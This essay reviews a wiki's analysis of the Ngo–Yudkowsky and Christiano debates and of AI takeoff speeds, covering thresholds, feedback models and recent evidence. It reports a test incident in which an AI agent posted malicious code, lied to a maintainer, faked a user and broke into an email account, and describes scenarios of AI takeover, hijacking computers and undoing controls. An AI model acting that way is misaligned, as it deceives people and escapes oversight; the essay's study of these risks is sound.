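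AI's development since then supports MIRI's diagnosis but makes its remedy look less promising. The leading systems are still large neural networks, and their developers can't explain most of the reasoning inside them, as M.2 would lead us to expect. But Dewey wrote that much of his remaining hope for HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the machine learning of the time, and that possibility now looks remote.

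### Ngo and Yudkowsky

Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* is a table of three of the conversations, with columns for a summary, Rice's thoughts and further reading. The row for Yudkowsky and Christiano is blank, and the other two rows are about Ngo.

In the exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Rice finds two main cruxes, both of which Soares had raised as moderator. One is whether "non-scary" AI, too limited to threaten everyone, could end the period in which somebody might build a dangerous one. Yudkowsky thinks this would take a very powerful AI, and Ngo seems to think it wouldn't. This is nearly the same question as M.1, though Rice doesn't point that out. Ngo's apparent answer is close to Cotton-Barratt's view that an AI might do something pivotal without being a general planner.

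The other crux is whether there will be a fairly long "pre-scary" period in which researchers can learn how to align stronger systems by studying weaker ones. Ngo seems to expect one. Yudkowsky would be surprised if AI stayed pre-scary for about five years while the economy boomed, but he knows of no single principle that rules it out.

Rice found the conversation frustrating because Ngo and Yudkowsky spent so long on how to argue and Ngo rarely stated his own opinions. Ngo explained the lack of progress differently. He thought that he and Yudkowsky had different attitudes toward high-level abstractions, and that this limited what they could settle about AI itself, according to a passage quoted in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), the discussion thread that closed the series. If he is right, the talk about method that annoyed Rice was part of the disagreement, and Rice's two cruxes result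 from it.

Rice found Ngo's written case for optimism harder to follow, calling it a "meandering sequence of points", and was still unsure of having understood it after several rereadings. In Rice's reconstruction, AGI will take some time because an AI that learns open-ended goals needs either slow feedback from the real world or rich artificial environments that are hard to build. Meanwhile, narrower AI will keep improving and will produce convincing examples of misalignment. These will persuade the United States and China to stop AI progress everywhere outside a joint project, which would take about as much competence as banning chemical and biological weapons. The only further reading listed for this row is "ASML", the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Rice presumably saw the company as a point of control.

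Rice put a question mark beside the step about the joint project, which is the weakest one. Keeping other countries out would not stop the United States and China from racing each other, or from building a misaligned AGI together. In the closing thread, Soares made a related complaint that almost no optimists described even one hopeful future in enough detail for anyone to check that its parts fit together.

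### Where they stand now

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Christiano has become much more worried too. In 2018 he told Yudkowsky that his work felt like continuous progress. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he was fairly optimistic about iterated amplification. He named several things that might change his mind, including whether AIs became deceptive and how they responded to simple oversight.

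In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Shivaune Field (2026) reported for Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'*. By a takeover he means that AIs pursuing their own goals run the world and people can no longer stop them. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development, but thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did.

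A week later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time unless the industry slows down. One reason was that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security can prevent theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months.

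One of his examples in Toronto bears on both of Rice's comparisons. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public software site. When a human maintainer got in the way, it lied, created a fake user to support its request and broke into an email account. P.1 assumes an overseer smarter than the AI, so this isn't a counterexample to it, but such an overseer would have to catch this kind of behavior. In Rice's reconstruction, Ngo expected convincing examples of this sort to move governments, but the United States and China have not stopped AI progress in response.

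## How the wiki analyses AI takeoff

### Five scenarios, four questions

People call a takeoff "fast" because it takes little time or because it puts one project far ahead of the others, and one can happen without the other. In the comparison table on Issawiki, Rice separates these two meanings by asking four questions about five scenarios. Will AI change the world significantly before it reaches some critical level of ability? Will there be an intelligence explosion, in which AIs design better AIs, which design better ones still? Will there be a discontinuity, meaning that one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else combined? Could one project gain a decisive strategic advantage?

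| Scenario | Large changes first? | Intelligence explosion? | Discontinuity? | Decisive strategic advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson's slow takeoff | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Drexler's AI services | Yes | No? | No | No? |

The second column may surprise a reader who knows Christiano's view only as "slow takeoff", because he thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, a definition that Yudkowsky disputes in Yudkowsky and Christiano. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate. "Continuous" is also a loose label. Rice points out on Issawiki that even a hard takeoff could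 follow a continuous but very steep curve.

Christiano and Hanson differ in only one cell of the table, where Rice put a question mark because Hanson has said he never disputed that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. Hanson disputes that one AI system could outgrow the rest of the world, which Christiano also doubts. Rice wonders whether Hanson's scenario differs only by including unnecessary details, such as the claim that better AI architectures give little advantage.

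*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) contains a more definite difference. It describes a model by Hanson of an economy that is run by computer emulations of human brains and doubles in size every few months. No agent in the model is smarter than a person, so the growth comes from having more workers rather than from minds designing better minds. On a strict definition of an intelligence explosion, Rice's hesitant "No?" is right about that model.

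Kokotajlo's row combines a decisive advantage with no discontinuity. Rice finds this combination unstable because a project that could dominate the world without a large lead in AI could probably get one soon afterward. Rice suggests asking instead whether anyone gains a decisive advantage and, if so, whether they gain it through a discontinuity.

Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a scenario in which AI changes the world gradually until it is slightly below human level in general intelligence, then crosses some threshold and leaps ahead. Rice checks which of the benefits Christiano lists for a slow takeoff would still hold in this scenario. People would still see that AI was going to transform the world, and governments would have time to respond. But safety methods tested on the earlier systems might not work on an AGI of a very different kind, and whoever built it first could still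 have a massive advantage.

Rice then suggests that Yudkowsky and Christiano may not disagree at all, because Yudkowsky talks about the speed of takeoff and Christiano about the period before it. But in the 2021 exchange, they do disagree about the period before takeoff. Yudkowsky says he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies, and that he would happily argue against a four-year doubling before then.

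### Big insights, small changes and thresholds

Much of the wiki's analysis goes back to a 2008 blog debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to get ahead by rapidly improving itself, which he called going "FOOM". In a comment quoted in Issawiki's *Secret sauce for intelligence*, Hanson says the key dispute is over "the lumpiness and number of key insights" that a general AI needs.

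Rice uses four terms for this dispute. A "secret sauce" is a big final breakthrough, and a "missing gear" is a small final change. Progress is "lumpy" if a few advances matter a great deal, instead of many small ones adding up. A "payoff threshold" is a level of ability at which an AI suddenly becomes much more useful, regardless of how it reached that level.

Issawiki's *Missing gear for intelligence* gives an example of a threshold. Suppose an AI with an IQ of 30 is useless for AI research, but one with an IQ of 35 can automate some part of it. The first project to reach 35 could then grow past all the others. The extra five points might come from a deep discovery about how minds work, which would be a secret sauce, or from a minor design tweak, which would be a missing gear. They might also come from buying more chips, in which case there is a threshold but no secret sauce or missing gear.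 In another version, many projects already have an AI with an IQ of 35, and one of them is the first to notice what it can do.

Rice uses this distinction to find a gap in Hanson's position. According to Issawiki's *Lumpiness*, Hanson seems to imagine that AI needs many small insights and that each makes it a little better. But perhaps most of the insights have almost no visible effect until one takes the AI over a threshold, causing a jump even though no single insight was large. So showing that AI progress comes in small pieces, as Hanson tries to do, isn't enough to rule out a sudden takeoff.

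Conversely, a secret sauce needn't produce a jump if hardware is the bottleneck. Researchers might discover everything important about intelligence early, then wait years for computers cheap enough to apply what they know, with AI improving steadily as prices fall. They might already have the secret sauce, if today's methods turn out to be enough.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives an economic reply to the threshold argument. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets went just over 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would see the benefit and spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. Rice asks in a note whether this assumes that people know where the threshold is. It does, which weakens the reply, because nobody can tell in advance which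 small improvement will make an AI useful for a new part of research.

### Evidence from apes, genomes and past inventions

Humans separated from chimpanzees fairly recently in evolutionary terms, and only humans do science. Rice lists this as evidence for both a secret sauce and a missing gear, because evolution must have added something quickly, but nobody knows whether it was large or small. Even Yudkowsky once called the comparison only a light suggestion of a threshold. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he grants that there was time for a good deal of complex adaptation, so human intelligence could be the sum of many changes.

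Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems and so should get useful intermediate ones. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing discoveries.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano in 2021 that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but far less than 10% of the impact. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest set of genetic changes gave humans abilities in a huge number of new areas at once. This is good evidence that such a change is possible, but weaker evidence that AI developers will find one before they build less general systems that transform the economy. Yudkowsky grants that current training methods somewhat favor Christiano's path.

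Rice gives two more comparisons to support the idea that small changes can produce large gains in ability. The first comes from Wei Dai, who points out that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have had much the same architecture as an ordinary professor's, so a few design tweaks might improve an AI by as much. The second is Kanzi, an ape who was much better than other apes at communicating with people. Rice calls him a chimpanzee, but he was a bonobo. Kanzi grew up watching researchers teach symbols to his adoptive mother, so his upbringing may explain his skill as much as his brain does.

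The argument from genome size is that an intelligent system needs no more built-in information than the human genome holds, which is about 750 megabytes, most of it unrelated to the brain. The system can learn the rest from experience. But 750 megabytes of English text would be more than 100 million words, so the limit leaves room for a great many separate insights unless the part that matters is far smaller. A short design can also take a long time to find.

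Hanson relies on the history of innovation, which economists have found consists mostly of small gains. He asks anyone who thinks AI is different to compile a dataset of software projects that shows it. AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology made more than ten years' worth of progress in one step. It had verified about five cases and found several other likely ones. It found no convincing argument that AGI would be another such case, though it considers the question open.

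AI Impacts and Rice also use "discontinuity" differently. AI Impacts means a jump relative to the past trend, while Rice's table is about whether one project gets ahead of everyone else. If a researcher published a breakthrough and every laboratory adopted it within a week, AI Impacts would call that a discontinuity and Rice wouldn't.

### What Yudkowsky expects the last step to be

Rice finds Yudkowsky's writing ambiguous about whether he believes in a secret sauce or a missing gear. Yudkowsky writes of "the secrets of computational neuroscience" and says that architecture is mostly about deep insights, which suggests a big breakthrough. Elsewhere he says that a seven-day lead could grow large enough for the leading AI to shut down its competitors. Rice takes this to mean the last step could be small.

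The seven-day example is weak evidence about how big the last step is, because a short lead shows only that the race is close. Two projects could be a week apart in reaching an enormous breakthrough, and if self-improvement is fast enough, that week would matter just as much.

*Hard Takeoff* suggests that the ambiguity also arises because Yudkowsky has several routes in mind. In one, a slowly improving AI takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a great many, and the extra hardware speeds up its improvement. This route needs neither a breakthrough nor a design tweak. In another, the AI becomes able to do AI theory as human researchers do, and he expects "the real FOOM" at that point. He complained in 2021 that people treat whichever example he gives as the one his whole view depends on. He may therefore never have had the single answer that Rice's question assumes.

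### The narrow window argument

Yudkowsky also has an argument that doesn't depend on what the last step is. People who spend the interest on a bond get a steady income, but if they reinvest it, their wealth grows exponentially. An AI that improves its own ability to improve itself is reinvesting in a much stronger sense. Yudkowsky thinks the process should either die out, because each improvement leads to too little further improvement, or explode. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compares to flying through a keyhole.

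Issawiki's *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* is mostly a collection of quotations. In one of them, Yudkowsky describes a different window, the range of human ability. He says AI is either overwhelmingly stupider or overwhelmingly smarter than people, and that AlphaGo was about equal to the best human players for "a week in late January". Even if the range is as narrow as he claims, AI could grow smoothly and pass through it quickly.

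The main argument puzzles Rice, who had heard that mathematical models usually produce a soft takeoff. Rice thinks this claim came from Christiano or Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, but is unsure, and links to a comment by Shlegeris as a possible counterargument.

A simple calculation, which comes from neither Rice nor Yudkowsky, shows why this matters. Suppose an AI's intelligence, I, starts at 1 and grows according to dI/dt = I^p, where the exponent p represents how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth.

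| p | I at t = 10 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | Keeps growing, at a falling percentage rate |
| 0.99 | about 14,000 | Keeps growing, at a falling percentage rate |
| 1 | about 22,000 | Grows exponentially forever |
| 1.01 | about 38,000 | Becomes infinite at t = 100 |
| 2 | none | Became infinite at t = 1 |

A gradual takeoff doesn't require p to be exactly 1, although Yudkowsky is right that exactly exponential growth does, and that small differences in feedback can lead to completely different outcomes. At p = 0.5, growth neither dies out nor explodes, and the AI's intelligence rises by more each year than the year before. Values of p slightly above and below 1 also give similar results for a long time, so people living through such a takeoff might see no explosion for most of it.

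The equation doesn't determine the value of p, or whether p stays the same as an AI uses up the easy improvements. The answer also depends on how we measure intelligence. If I grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and nobody has shown which of the two is the true measure. Yudkowsky expected so many bottlenecks and sudden gains that he thought no mathematics could predict the path in detail. When a commenter objected that this should also stop him from ruling out a soft takeoff, he replied that estimating the size of a keyhole, here the range of conditions that would produce a soft takeoff, is easier than predicting an exact path. That is true, but he still needs a reason to think the range is small.

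Rice also links to a post, apparently *Modelling Continuous Progress*, that makes gradual takeoff look less like a coincidence. In its model, a number d sets how abruptly AI begins to contribute to its own improvement. An infinite d gives a sudden switch at the level of AGI, and a wide range of lower values gives a smoother start. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks self-improvement must begin all at once. But d controls how the feedback begins, and Yudkowsky's argument is about how strong it is afterward, so a smooth start can still lead to an explosion.

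The time each round of improvement takes also matters. Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor as an example of a chain reaction. Each neutron in it led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction took two minutes to double only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The physicist Enrico Fermi deliberately kept the reaction within a very narrow window by using a control rod. Yudkowsky warns that an AI, unlike a pile of uranium, might undo the controls placed on it.

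In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that if each round takes at least some minimum time, intelligence can't become infinite by any particular date, however much each round adds. If each round in the p = 2 example above takes one unit of time, intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round. Growth this fast would be frightening even if intelligence never became infinite. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the rounds could become arbitrarily short, because training a model or making a new chip takes time.

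### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best recent case for a secret sauce is by Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that large language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he sees as roughly one learning algorithm repeated across the brain. The algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it let people invent farming, computers and rockets without being redesigned.

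Byrnes expects that once researchers get this kind of AI to do anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of work will take it to superintelligence, which could take two years or almost no time. He also guesses that training a human-level version would need about as much hardware as one gaming computer has. If so, Rice's hardware bottleneck would disappear, and the secret sauce would produce a jump. His argument depends heavily on this guess, which he bases largely on his opinions about what the brain computes.

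Byrnes's takeoff scenario doesn't need self-improvement. He thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized AIs doing AI research, since an AI good enough at research to start an intelligence explosion would already have the general competence that makes it dangerous. Christiano objects that somebody would have found such a valuable idea by now. Byrnes replies that people were slow to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

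Byrnes also predicts that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. That prediction is harder to accept now that AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Rice had considered that machine learning systems, not people, might discover the secret sauce, but he says he isn't sure he would care, because he is worried about what comes after the discovery. Such a discovery by machine learning systems now looks much more likely than it did when Byrnes wrote.

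Anthropic's figures are more direct evidence about AI doing AI research. The company estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI therefore took on a substantial share of the work well before it could do all of it, as Christiano's view implies. But the rise took only six months, so it is also a little like Rice's example of an AI going from an IQ of 30 to 35.

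The share of the work Claude does doesn't determine how fast research progresses. If 26% of the work took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 35% faster. The effect could be much larger if Claude also speeds up the people it works with or does research that nobody would otherwise have done. We can't tell from the estimate which of these cases holds, so we can't use it to determine whether p is above or below 1.

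Others have tried to measure the feedback. AI Impacts said it would take the intelligence explosion argument more seriously if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) provides some of that evidence. It concludes that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly speed up progress.

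Forecasters still disagree widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November 2026 that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Two weeks later he published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.
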